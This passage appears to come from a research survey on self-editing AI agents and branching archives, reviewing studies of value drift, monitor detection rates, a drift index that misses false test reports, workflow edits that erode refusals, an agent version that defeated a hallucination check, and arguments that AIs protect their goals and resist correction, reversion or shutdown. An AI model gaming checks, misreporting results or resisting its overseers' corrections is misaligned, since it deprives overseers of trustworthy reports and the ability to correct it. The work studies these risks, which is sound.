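*SEABench* pairs each self-editing agent with a copy that never edits itself, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the agent would have failed the later tests anyway. The agent works as a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar and finances. It first does five ordinary tasks, during which it may edit one part of its scaffold (its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools). The researchers then switch off editing and give both agents five tests in which a habit from the earlier tasks could cause harm. They ran 48 such sequences with each of three models, for 720 tests in all.

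The self-editing agents failed 316 of the 720 tests. The twins failed none, because the researchers kept only tests that the twin had passed, then reworded them up to five times in search of a version that the self-editing agent would fail and the twin would not. The result shows that self-edits can lead to failures, but not how often they do.

The full set of 3,435 attempts, including the rejected wordings, is more informative. Both agents failed in 591 cases, only the self-editing agent failed in 514, and only the twin failed in 242. So in over half of the cases where the self-editing agent failed, the twin, which made no edits, failed too.

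A judge model checked whether each selected failure could be traced to a particular edit. In one example, an agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Such flaws can be hard to notice in an agent's reasoning. A monitor that read one model's reasoning caught about 90% of harmful outputs after edits to instructions or memory, but only 55% after edits to tools.

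The twin differs from the self-editing agent in every edit, so comparing the two can show only the effect of the whole process. The researchers note that isolating the effect of one edit requires two agents that differ only in that edit. An archive already contains many such pairs, because a parent and its child usually differ by a single edit.

### An old self-description with new memories

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether undoing an edit to an agent's self-description restores its earlier behaviour once the agent has built up memories. The April 2026 experiment used GPT-4.1 mini and two self-descriptions. The original told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the edited one told it to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. While the edited description was in place, the agent received messages from a user who wanted fast answers, and it stored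 memories of those messages. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

A stronger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers to five workplace problems from 1 to 7. One problem was whether to approve a suspicious payment.

| Condition | Self-description | Memories | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | original | no | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
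| Edit only | edited | no | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | edited | yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | original | yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history and not only on its current settings. A piece of iron, for example, can stay magnetic after someone removes the magnet. Tallam's hysteresis ratio divides the change that remains after the reversion by the change that was there before it:

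```
ratio = (reverted − control) / (edit and memory − control)
      = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0)
      = 0.68
```

A ratio of 0 would mean that behaviour had returned completely, and 1 would mean that the reversion had no effect. About two-thirds of the shift towards a decisive style therefore remained. The ratio varies by trait. For awareness of uncertainty, it is (7.0 − 4.0) / (7.0 − 3.8), or 0.94, so restoring the description had almost no effect on that trait.

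The last column shows how much an agent's behaviour can differ from a value it states. After the reversion, the agent's description again called for care, but its answers no longer matched that description well. Someone who read only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and it covers only five tasks and one family of models. It also lacks an important control, an agent that kept the original description throughout. The user's messages asked outright for speed and few caveats, and one began with "please remember", so such an agent might have stored the same requests and followed them just as closely. We therefore can't tell whether the memories preserved the edited character or simply contained a user's preferences. Tallam also wrote both descriptions, so the agent contributed only its memory.

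### The Goal Drift Index

All of these measures need a specific disposition to look for. In March 2026, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a general alarm, the Goal Drift Index, which compares an agent's current answer with its first answer to the same task:

```
GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional
```

The four terms measure different kinds of change:

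- Semantic drift is the change in meaning. A model turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the drift is (1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings) / 2.
- Lexical drift is the difference in how often each word occurs.
- Structural drift is the average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1.
- Distributional drift is the distance between the embeddings of recent answers and those of the baseline.

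Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match people's judgements of which answers had drifted, and set the alarm threshold at 0.44. Because the index always compares each answer with the first one, it can detect a slow change that would be too small to notice from one version to the next.

But a change in text is a poor guide to a change in values. Suppose an agent first reports honestly that two tests failed. Later it either gives the same report as a long bulleted list or writes, in almost the same words, that all tests passed. The index might look like this (the numbers are invented):

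| Later answer | Semantic | Lexical | Structural | Distributional | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report in a new format | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| False report in the old format | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The harmless change scores four times as high as the lie.

The experiment's results suggest the same weakness. Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. On factual questions, the index averaged 0.354, well below the threshold, but separate checks found 170 rule violations on those questions, including 91 fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index also can't detect a fault present from the start. If an agent's first answer is dishonest, the index shows no drift when the agent stays dishonest but does show drift when it becomes honest.

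The threshold also calls for some caution because the paper gives conflicting figures for the number of calibration tasks (6 or 18) and the share of main tasks that converged (27.5% or 91.5%). The model's task in each cycle was to improve an answer, so the experiment is more about revised answers than revised agents.

### From single lines to archives

Of these studies, the workflow experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* comes closest to using an archive. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches a tree of possible workflows and can return to earlier ones. It ran for 20 iterations and scored workflows only on coding. The first workflow was a single model call, and the best one made three independent attempts and then had a model choose among them. The refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

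The researchers found that the final step tended to choose the more detailed answer, even when it was more harmful. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step always chooses an answer over a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts do. That would be 0.363³ of the time, or about 4.8%, which is close to the measured rate. An edit can therefore remove most of an agent's refusals while each call to the foundation model remains as cautious as before.

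The fifth edit in the lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent is very similar, since it also has a model choose among up to three candidates. If that agent had stopped refusing requests, its SWE-bench score would not have changed. Shao and colleagues tested only the first and the best workflow for safety, so their results don't show whether workflows on other branches of AFlow's tree kept refusing.

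In the prompt, memory and reversion experiments, no outer loop selected versions by score. In an archive, a shift in values that raises the score will spread to many descendants, while one that lowers it will tend to die out. Values could therefore drift faster or slower in an archive than these experiments measured, depending on how the disposition relates to the score. A high score can also come from the wrong kind of change, as in version 114 of the hallucination run.

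The memory results apply only to systems whose versions inherit memories. The early decline that Zhao and colleagues observed is therefore more relevant to Hyperagents and Group-Evolving Agents, which can pass on notes or logs, than to the Darwin Gödel Machine. How a system stores memories also affects the reversion experiment, because returning to an archived version undoes the influence of later memories only if each version has its own memories instead of a store shared by all versions.

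Archives also tend to be wide rather than deep. Only six edits separate the first and best agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, and three in the Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot run. Neither comes close to a line of 101 edits, and differences between branches are likely to matter more in archives than changes along a single line. Of these studies, only Stroganov's measures such differences, by how much the words in prompts overlap between branches that all separated at the root.

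## One agent, many agents or one lineage

When two branches of an archive end up with different values, they can be described as two agents or as one agent that has developed in two directions. The choice doesn't change the measurements, but it does change what "the agent passed its safety test" means. If the branches are two agents, the statement applies only to the one that took the test. Treating them as a single agent makes it seem to cover versions that nobody tested.

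Philosophers have developed several accounts of identity for people who divide, and the accounts give different answers for an archive. Suppose that version 1 has produced two children (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Benchmark score | Reports a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parent) | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 80% |

Version 2 scores higher, while version 3 behaves more like the parent. All three call the same foundation model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives version 2 a 61% chance of being the next parent, version 3 a 30% chance and version 1 a 9% chance, so the search is more likely to continue from the child that is less like its parent.

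### Parfit's replica on Mars

In the usual philosophical case of fission, a surgeon divides a person's brain and transplants the halves into two new bodies. The original body is gone, and the two survivors have equal claims to be the original person. An archive differs from this case because the parent remains, its children are unequal, and no version runs until a program calls it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case that is closer to an archive. A scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica, who seems to remember pressing the button on Earth. Later, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but with heart damage that will be fatal within days. Until then, the traveller and the replica can talk by two-way television. Parfit calls this second version the Branch-Line Case.

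When the scanner destroys the original, the machine seems like a fast way to travel. When the traveller and the replica are both alive, they seem to be two people, since the replica feels nothing if someone pinches the traveller. Parfit (1987) still calls the traveller's prospect "about as good as ordinary survival", rather than almost as bad as ordinary death. The replica has the same memories and intentions, will look after the traveller's children and can finish the traveller's book.

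On this view, identity does not survive branching, but what matters about survival may. Parfit calls this relation R, which is psychological continuity and connectedness, including links such as memories and intentions. Moore and Gottlieb point out in their course notes, *Never forget where you came from*, that identity is all or nothing, whereas R comes in degrees.

A linear system that overwrites its current version resembles the first scanner, except that the copy has been edited. An archive resembles the second scanner, but without the heart damage. Version 1 is still in the archive, so neither version 2 nor version 3 is version 1. But version 3 keeps almost all of version 1's habits, while version 2 keeps only some of them. Someone who valued version 1 for its honest reports would lose little by switching to version 3.

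SICA comes even closer to the Branch-Line Case. Once version 2 beats version 1, SICA keeps version 1 but never edits it again, so version 1's own line ends.

Parfit's relation R (psychological connectedness and continuity) has limits when applied to scaffolds. Parfit asks what a person has reason to care about, and there is no evidence that a scaffold cares about its future. A child in the Darwin Gödel Machine also starts without its parent's conversations, so R could hold between them only through skills and habits in the code. Systems that pass on notes or logs are closer to Parfit's cases.

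Another problem, which *Fission, sameness, and survival* points out, is that R also holds between branches. Versions 2 and 3 have much in common, but neither is the other's future. According to the paper, Parfit's approach must therefore accept a circular notion of identity, give up R as an account of survival in the ordinary sense, or admit that talk of a person "branching" has no content. This is less of a problem in an archive because it records each child's parent, so anyone can tell a descendant from a sibling without measuring their similarity.

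It is also unclear whether a version still exists while it isn't running. Parfit imagines a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view the watch doesn't exist during that month, and on another it exists in pieces. A version's code remains in storage while its process is stopped. If the provider withdraws the foundation model in the meantime, one of the parts is missing, and the stored code alone can't bring back the same behaviour.

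### Lewis: several agents from the start

The philosopher David Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense idea that identity is what matters in survival. *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis, 1983) treats a person as a series of brief stages, each related to the others by mental continuity and connectedness (the relation R). On this view, if a person divides, there were two persons all along, and they shared their early stages.

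In the example this gives three agents, because the parent continues too: version 1 throughout, version 1 followed by version 2, and version 1 followed by version 3. The count depends on what happens later. The archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run held the first agent and 41 working children. If every stored version continues beside its children, 42 agents shared the first agent's code before the first edit.

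In *All the World's a Stage*, Sider (1996) finds it hard to believe that two people are present before a division. If there are two, he asks, why do we see only one, and why don't they weigh twice as much? Lewis can reply that the two people share a single stage at that time, and that we sometimes count things as one when they share a part. For example, we say that someone who crosses two roads where they run together crosses one road. Sider answers that we really count by identity, so there are still literally two people.

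A very long line can also increase the number of agents. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, explains that if a life is long enough for someone to change gradually into a very different person, Lewis counts each stretch of a certain length as a person. GPT-4o's unbranched line of 101 prompt edits might then contain many overlapping agents.

A more useful part of the account is the difference between two wishes that the people in a shared stage could have:

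- Weak: let at least one of us survive.
- Strong: let all of us survive.

Lewis illustrates the weak wish with an insurance scheme from Justin Leiber's *Beyond Rejection*. Someone periodically records your mind, and if you die in an accident, the latest recording goes into a new body. The person who dies after the recording does not come back, but someone who shared that person's life up to the recording lives on. Anyone content with this has mainly the weak wish.

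A backup of an agent is this kind of insurance. The same distinction applies to values. Version 3 is enough if the goal is for at least one version to keep reporting 80% of failed tests, but version 2 already does not meet the goal if every version has to do so.

### Nozick: the closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed a different rule in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A later thing is the original if it continues the original closely enough and nothing else continues it as closely. If two later things tie for closest, neither is the original.

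Version 3 is a closer continuer of version 1 than version 2 is in behaviour, but the two tie on the foundation model's weights. The stored version 1 is at least as close as either child on both measures and closer in code, so no child can be the original while the archive keeps its parent. If someone deletes version 1, version 3 becomes the original by the standard of behaviour, even though its code has not changed.

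Under this rule, the same small edit creates a new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the parent remains in the archive, but only changes the existing agent in the linear variant, which has no archive. The usual objection, as Sider expresses it, is that if someone would survive as one of two later people when the other did not exist, the mere presence of the other should not prevent it.

Nozick's rule still matches how people talk about these systems. It sounds natural to say that the agent has improved when a new version replaces the old one, but if the old version is still available, people are more likely to say that the agent has produced a better one.

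### Stage theory and its odd future tense

Sider suggests that a person simply is a momentary stage, not the whole series. A statement about a person's future is true if it holds for some later stage that counts as that person's counterpart:

```
"x will be F" is true if and only if
some later counterpart of x is F
```

A person who is about to divide into Fred and Ed will be Fred and will also be Ed, but will never be both at once, because no later stage of that person is both. In the same way, version 1 will score 55% and will also score 42%, but it will never have both scores at once.

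The theory removes the contradiction in fission, but it makes statements about the future very weak, because they need to hold for only one counterpart. "This agent will still report 80% of failed tests" and "This agent will report only half of them" are both true if one counterpart reports 80% and another reports half. Someone who wants a guarantee about the whole archive has to say "in every branch".

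Sider also argues that identity over time can hold in one direction but not the other. In his example, a suburban man called Mitty gets up every night to fight crime. At night he remembers his days, but by day he remembers nothing of his nights. Sider concludes that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but Daytime Mitty will not be Nighttime Mitty. Memory connects a later self to an earlier one. Anticipation and intention connect an earlier self to a later one, and Daytime Mitty neither anticipates his nights nor forms intentions about them.

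A parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is in a similar position. Version 2 carries version 1's code, but when version 1 runs again, its code contains nothing from version 2. In Hyperagents, a parent can find out what its children have done, because its meta agent can read the whole archive.

Sider also considers what someone who has divided many times should expect. If one survivor always wakes in a red room and the other in a blue one, it seems reasonable to be 50% confident of waking in the red room, even though stage theory implies that both outcomes are certain. An archive adds unequal probabilities to this puzzle, since the outer loop is twice as likely to edit version 2 next as version 3. But these are the chances that versions 2 and 3 will have children of their own, so version 1 can't use them to judge which child it should expect to become.

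### When two branches contribute to one version

The accounts also differ on fusion. Suppose version 4 has version 2's code and an edit based on version 3's experience, as can happen in Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine. On Lewis's account, two agents with separate pasts could share version 4 as a later stage. Parfit could treat version 4 as a continuation of both, to different degrees. By Nozick's rule, version 4 is neither version 2 nor version 3, because both are still in the archive and each is its own closest continuer.

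Under stage theory, version 4 was once both version 2 and version 3, if experience is enough to make an earlier version its counterpart. If only inherited code counts, version 4 was never version 3. Stage theory is compatible with either criterion, and the two systems' own records also differ on which one applies.

### The archive and its outer loop as one agent

The titles of the technical papers often present the whole system as one thing and its products as many. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper's full title describes a single machine and the evolution of "self-improving agents". The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper's title describes a self-improving machine that develops coding agents. SICA is "a self-improving coding agent", although its archive stores every version separately.

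If the whole system is one agent, that agent could be the archive together with its outer loop. This explains how one system can improve over a run even though each stored version stays the same. The outer loop has a single budget, measures every version the same way, and can return to an older version when a branch does badly.

But the outer loop has little control over how its versions behave. It controls when each version runs, while the scaffold and the foundation model determine what the version does. In the hallucination run, the outer loop could not stop version 114 from defeating the check. People who deploy the best version from the archive also normally do so without the outer loop.

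In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) offer a criterion for such cases by distinguishing two kinds of identity that the law needs. Thin identity connects an AI's actions to a responsible human. Thick identity divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that caused the harm.

Their example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is satisfied when either one gets what she wants, Anna may even confess to protect Betty, so the law has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

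Thin identity is fairly easy to establish for an archive that one laboratory runs, as long as a log records which version took each action. Thick identity would require evidence about the versions' goals, which the experiments did not collect. A common foundation model is not enough, because the versions may still have different goals. Linked test results are not enough either. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a child's test results affect its ancestors' chances of having more children, but this does not show that the child has the goal of helping its ancestors succeed.

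The choice of unit also affects safety measures. Arbel and colleagues point out that if all instances of a model shared one set of goals, the model would have no reason to resist the end of a single conversation. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly to reduce resistance to shutdown, but this would not reduce it if the goals belong to something other than the weights. In an archive with one frozen foundation model, preserving only the weights would lose every difference between the versions.

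Arbel and colleagues propose creating stable units through a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AIs run. These AIs would have reason to give control only to others that share their goals, because a bad choice could lose the company money and computing power. Companies with badly matched managers would tend to fail. An archive does not create this pressure, because the versions usually have no control over the budget and the outer loop keeps them whether or not their goals match. The closest case is the trial in which the newest hyperagent picked the parents, but it did not control the tests or the number of iterations.

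### The clade as an individual

The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is an individual, not a kind. Gold is a kind, since any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. On Hull's view, a species is more like a single organism. It has a beginning and an end, and organisms are parts of it by descent, even if they differ greatly from one another.

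A clade of agents fits this description well. Versions 2 and 3 are parts of version 1's clade however much they change, while an exact imitation that someone wrote independently is not. This also helps explain the Huxley-Gödel Machine's estimates, because a clade's results can improve while the code of its first member stays the same.

However, the clade has two weaknesses as an answer to "which agent is this?" Clades are nested, so every version belongs to its own clade and to those of all its ancestors, and the tree gives no reason to choose one level over another. The members of a clade also need not interact or behave alike. Hull thought that interbreeding and other processes could hold a species together, but separate branches of the Darwin Gödel Machine exchange nothing. Versions 96 and 114 belonged to the same clade, though only version 96 had largely stopped inventing test results.

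Sharing between branches makes an archive more cohesive. The five best agents from Group-Evolving Agents had almost the same contributors, so this archive is more like an interbreeding species. But the individual is then the whole archive or a large part of it, because experience passes between clades.

### Sameness without a shared history

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, take the opposite approach to Hull's. They propose that two systems are the same "functional self" if they now have similar memories, beliefs and aims, and if these guide their behaviour in similar ways. History matters only through its effect on this present state. On this view, two agents that reach the same state by different routes are the same self. Copies of one agent gradually become different selves as their experiences diverge.

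A functional self has four parts: self-attribution (treating certain memories and goals as one's own), autobiographical memory, a self-model with beliefs, and goals with evaluations. A similar personality without the memories does not count as the same self, and neither do stored memories that no longer affect decisions.

The criterion fits some features of an archive very well. When the outer loop runs version 1 again, it restores version 1's earlier state without anything its descendants acquired. Version 3 would be more similar to it than version 2. But most of these agents start new tasks without memories of old ones, so they probably have too little autobiographical memory to be functional selves in more than a weak sense.

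Hyperagents that keep notes on earlier versions are better candidates. Yoshizawa and Kanai propose a test that would suit them. A researcher presents the same past event either as the agent's own action or as another agent's, and checks whether the agent's later decisions change. If a hyperagent used a note about an earlier edit the same way under both descriptions, it would be treating the note as useful information, not specifically as part of its own past.

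Yoshizawa and Kanai also distinguish the number of selves from the number of systems that have them. Two identical copies are one functional self but two candidate welfare subjects, systems for which things may go well or badly. If welfare depends on goals, the copies have the same interests, and deleting one need not frustrate those interests while the other continues. The possible harm grows as the copies diverge, so a simple precaution is to save an agent's contents before deleting it. An archive already does this. If welfare depends on experience instead, each copy may have to count separately.

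How an agent describes itself may also affect its behaviour. Yoshizawa and Kanai cite two papers on this. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) found that different ways of framing an AI's identity can change what it does and what it reports about itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* found that training a model on a new self-conception changed its stated choices about modification and copying. In an archive, an edit to the prompt could therefore change whether a version accepts further edits, though this would not prove that the new self-description is correct.

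### The archive as a population

One can also treat the archive as a population instead of looking for a single agent at that level. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith describes populations whose members vary, resemble their parents and reproduce at different rates. Some are clear cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal.

The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the basic conditions for evolution by selection. Its agents vary, they inherit much of their parents' advantage, and those that score well are more likely to become parents, other things being equal. Its best score could therefore rise a long way even though the average edit hardly helped. This is puzzling if we think of the system as one agent improving itself.

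Godfrey-Smith calls things that need outside machinery to reproduce "scaffolded reproducers". Viruses, which depend on cells, are one example. The term is unrelated to an agent's scaffold, but a parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine fits the category because it needs the outer loop to turn its edit into a stored child.

An archive is an unusual population in some respects. Its members don't have to die, so the first agent can still have children when its distant descendants are having theirs. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the language model o1 designs many of the changes, so they are not random mutations. In Godfrey-Smith's clear cases of Darwinian populations, differences in reproduction depend mainly on the members' own features. The Huxley-Gödel Machine departs further from these cases, because an agent's chance of having more children also depends on its descendants' results.

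A population also need not have a shared goal or act as a unit. Moore and Gottlieb quote Godfrey-Smith's claim in a later book, *Metazoa*, that evolution in animals "puts a premium on coherent action". An animal whose legs move in different directions will probably fail as a whole. But if two branches of an archive work against each other's methods, the outer loop can keep both. The population view therefore explains how the versions improve but gives no reason to attribute one set of values to all of them.

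It explains much less about linear systems, which have no lasting population to select from.

### What has to stay fixed

All these descriptions need something that stays the same while the rest changes. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) expresses this requirement in linear algebra. In its model, the operation U updates a system and the operation D labels its parts. If UD = DU, labeling the parts before the update gives the same result as labeling them after, so the distinctions between the parts survive.

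A system with two parts, x and y, gives a simple illustration. Let D multiply the first part by 1 and the second by 2, so that D(x, y) = (x, 2y), and compare two updates:

```
U(x, y) = (2x, y)        UD(x, y) = (2x, 2y)
                         DU(x, y) = (2x, 2y)

U(x, y) = (x + y, y)     UD(x, y) = (x + 2y, 2y)
                         DU(x, y) = (x + y, 2y)
```

The order makes no difference when the update only doubles x, but it changes the result when the update adds y to x, because that mixes the two parts. No other way of splitting the system in two would keep the parts separate under that update either.

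Perrier calls self-modification weak if some identifying structure survives both operations and the system's representation of itself. Strong self-modification disturbs every labelled part, and Perrier argues that it generally leaves no structure that identifies the system unconditionally. Calling it the same system then means choosing something to hold fixed.

The model is too abstract to determine whether version 2 is the same agent as version 1. Real scaffolds are programs, and nobody has shown how to represent their edits as linear operations. The result also depends on which parts one chooses to label. But the point about fixed structure applies directly to an archive. Perrier notes that for ordinary software, outside records such as source control determine which program continues which. In an archive, the outer loop's record of parents and children serves this purpose.

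The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests and its rule for picking parents stay the same throughout a run. Perrier, however, describes it as changing both its agents and the framework that evaluates them, while leaving something fixed.

### The systems compared

None of these systems changes the foundation model's weights, so the table leaves them out except where the model itself makes the selection. When an edit leaves the earlier version in place, "the agent" is ambiguous unless someone names a version.

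| System | What persists | What a successful edit replaces | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | The running process and its history | Parts of the same program | The agent itself |
| STOP | The meta-utility and the outer loop | The current improver | The current improver, using the meta-utility |
| SICA | Every version, as a record | The only possible parent, if the child scores higher | A fixed rule that picks the highest score |
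| Darwin Gödel Machine | Every working version | Nothing | A fixed rule with some chance, based on scores and numbers of children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Every stored version | Nothing | A fixed rule with some chance, based on the results of clades |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Stored versions and their experience | Nothing | A fixed rule based on performance and novelty |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Stored versions and their logs | Nothing | The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule, though a comparison can redirect the edit to another agent |
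| Hyperagents | Stored versions, including their meta agents | Nothing | A fixed rule, or the newest version's rule in one trial |
| AgentBreeder | The meta agent and the stored scaffolds | Nothing | A fixed rule based on skill and safety |
| AIDE², main run | AIDE-human, which writes every edit | The best research agent, if the new one gets a higher grade | A fixed rule based on hidden scores |
| ELITE | The editing procedure and its checks | The current agent | The foundation model, subject to fixed checks |

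## How to track values in a branching archive

An agent that can rewrite its own program could in principle rewrite its values too, so anyone who wants to know whether values have changed in an archive has to measure them. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) predicts that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, the rules by which they rank outcomes, from modification. If this were true of coding agents, an archive would need little monitoring, since every parent would take care to pass on its values. But the argument for this prediction assumes conditions that an archive with an outer loop does not meet.

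### Judging a change by present goals

An agent considering a change to its goals can judge the change only by its present goals. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps at an arsonist's suggestion. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present goals, because the agent would go on to destroy the books it now loves.

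Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the stored function is zero. The function could take up so much memory that the agent would benefit from deleting unused parts of it. Or the agent could deter attackers by changing its function to value revenge and letting them see the change.

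In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proved a formal version of the argument for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, then worked out when the argument fails. In their model, every action has two parts:

```
action at time t = (move in the world, utility function for time t + 1)
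```

An agent that leaves its goals alone simply picks its present utility function again. What it picks depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Foresees how a change affects its later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Makes no difference | Adopts a goal that is always satisfied |
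| Ignorant | Its present utility function | No | Is indifferent to changes and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest value. A hedonistic agent makes the replacement, because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. A realistic agent declines, because it still judges the future by the number of wins, and its future self would stop trying to win.

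An agent therefore keeps its goals only if it foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its present goals. The proof also assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows which of its actions would modify it. The proof does not rule out another kind of cheating, in which the agent leaves its utility function alone but tampers with the chess program to make it report false wins. A realistic agent is also not necessarily safe, because if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

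### When the outer loop picks the successor

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent's own action determines its successor. The model explicitly excludes changes that somebody else makes to the utility function. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent writes a child, but the outer loop decides which version makes the next edit.

In a made-up example, a parent solves 40% of its tasks and writes ten working children. Nine of them report failed tests as honestly as the parent does, and also score 40%. The tenth no longer reports failures honestly because of a careless edit, and scores 55%. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, the tenth child has a 20% chance of being the next parent, more than twice the roughly 9% chance of each honest child.

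The parent also could not withdraw the child from the archive, even if it could recognise its mistake. The outer loop can select only from what the parents write, so parents could still limit how far values move, but only if all of them were careful. Nobody has shown that these coding agents compare an edit with their current values.

The goal-preservation argument fits the linear systems somewhat better than the branching ones. Gödel Agent decides for itself which changes to keep, and STOP's current improver picks the next improver. Neither is close to the optimal planner in the proof; STOP, for example, lost its limits on model calls.

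### Whether an agent should want a better version

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts that agents protect their goals and concludes that many capable AIs would prefer not to improve themselves. Salib argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a highly capable AI might threaten people. Words such as "fear" and "want" are shorthand here for how a goal-seeking system would act, whatever goes on inside it.

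In Salib's example, AI1, which makes paper clips, considers creating a more capable AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for resources. They may still compete if AI2 gets an exact copy of AI1's goal. If that goal gives AI1 credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the copy gives AI2 credit only for its own, so AI2 has a reason to push AI1 aside.

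AI1 could instead connect AI2 to the same reward, so that neither can gain without the other. But training often produces goals that differ from the reward. For example, AI1 may have come to value bending metal into paper clips because bending earned reward during training. AI2 might discover that casting them is faster and come to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement as measured by the reward, even though it would be a failure by AI1's actual goals.

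Salib says that AI1 should not create AI2, whether by building a separate system or by editing itself, if AI2 would not share AI1's goals. He adds that this point concerns the content of goals, not metaphysical identity. One can therefore accept it without deciding whether AI2 is "really" AI1.

The conclusion depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising the risk, improving oneself, and making an improved version share one's goals. Salib expects recognition to come first because it is easiest, and control over the new version's goals to come last. An AI with only the first two abilities would pause its self-improvement, so Salib predicts a plateau at roughly human-level capability if the decision is left to AIs. The archive experiments don't test this prediction, because their agents edit themselves when a program prompts them to.

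*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. Each position can be true for some kinds of change. Salib concedes that faster hardware would be relatively low-risk, though a very large increase in speed might still alter an AI's priorities. Salib's argument is clearest for retraining, which changes the model's weights. A better file-editing command seems much safer, but some scaffold edits change behaviour too. When AFlow's search added a final selection step, the agent stopped refusing most harmful requests.

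Another reply is that an AI could improve in small steps, test each one, and return to a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answers that the changed AI would not want to go back because it would protect its new goals. This is a serious problem for an agent that controls its own backups. In an archive, the outer loop can run an older version regardless of what the newer one prefers, as long as the newer one cannot alter the outer loop or the stored files.

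Selection also limits how much one agent's caution could achieve. A version that declined to edit itself would leave no descendants, and the archive would fill with descendants of versions that complied.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, reaches the same conclusion as Salib by a different argument. Because such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals over time are essentially the same problem, which the paper calls robust delegation.

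Each version in an archive needs to be compared with its parent, whether the versions count as one agent or many. This comparison is difficult for two reasons. An agent that cannot state exactly what it wants cannot check whether a successor wants the same thing. And a successor is useful only if it can handle situations that the original does not understand, which is where the original is least able to judge it.

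### Three quantities in one tree

In an archive, a change in values can mean drift along a lineage, spread between branches, or a shift in the archive's average. Keeping the change in each edit small limits drift and spread in different ways.

Suppose no edit changes the rate at which an agent reports failed tests by more than 0.02, or two percentage points. After five edits, a version can differ from the first agent by at most 0.10. But another version, also five edits deep, may have moved by 0.10 in the opposite direction, so the two can differ by 0.20. In general, the limit depends on the number of edits on the path between two versions:

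```
largest difference = 0.02 × (edits from the last common ancestor to version a
                           + edits from the last common ancestor to version b)
```

If the branches separate at the first agent, the path has ten edits, so a tree only five edits deep can contain as large a difference as an unbranched line of ten edits. If the branches share their first three edits, the path has four edits and the limit is 0.08.

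These limits are worst cases. If every edit moved the rate up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, the difference between two versions ten edits apart would have a standard deviation of about 0.06. Selecting versions by a score that rises or falls with honesty could push the difference closer to 0.20.

The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly. The archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run held 42 agents, which form 41 parent-child pairs but 861 pairs in all. Someone who approved each edit by comparing the child with its parent would have checked fewer than 5% of the pairs.

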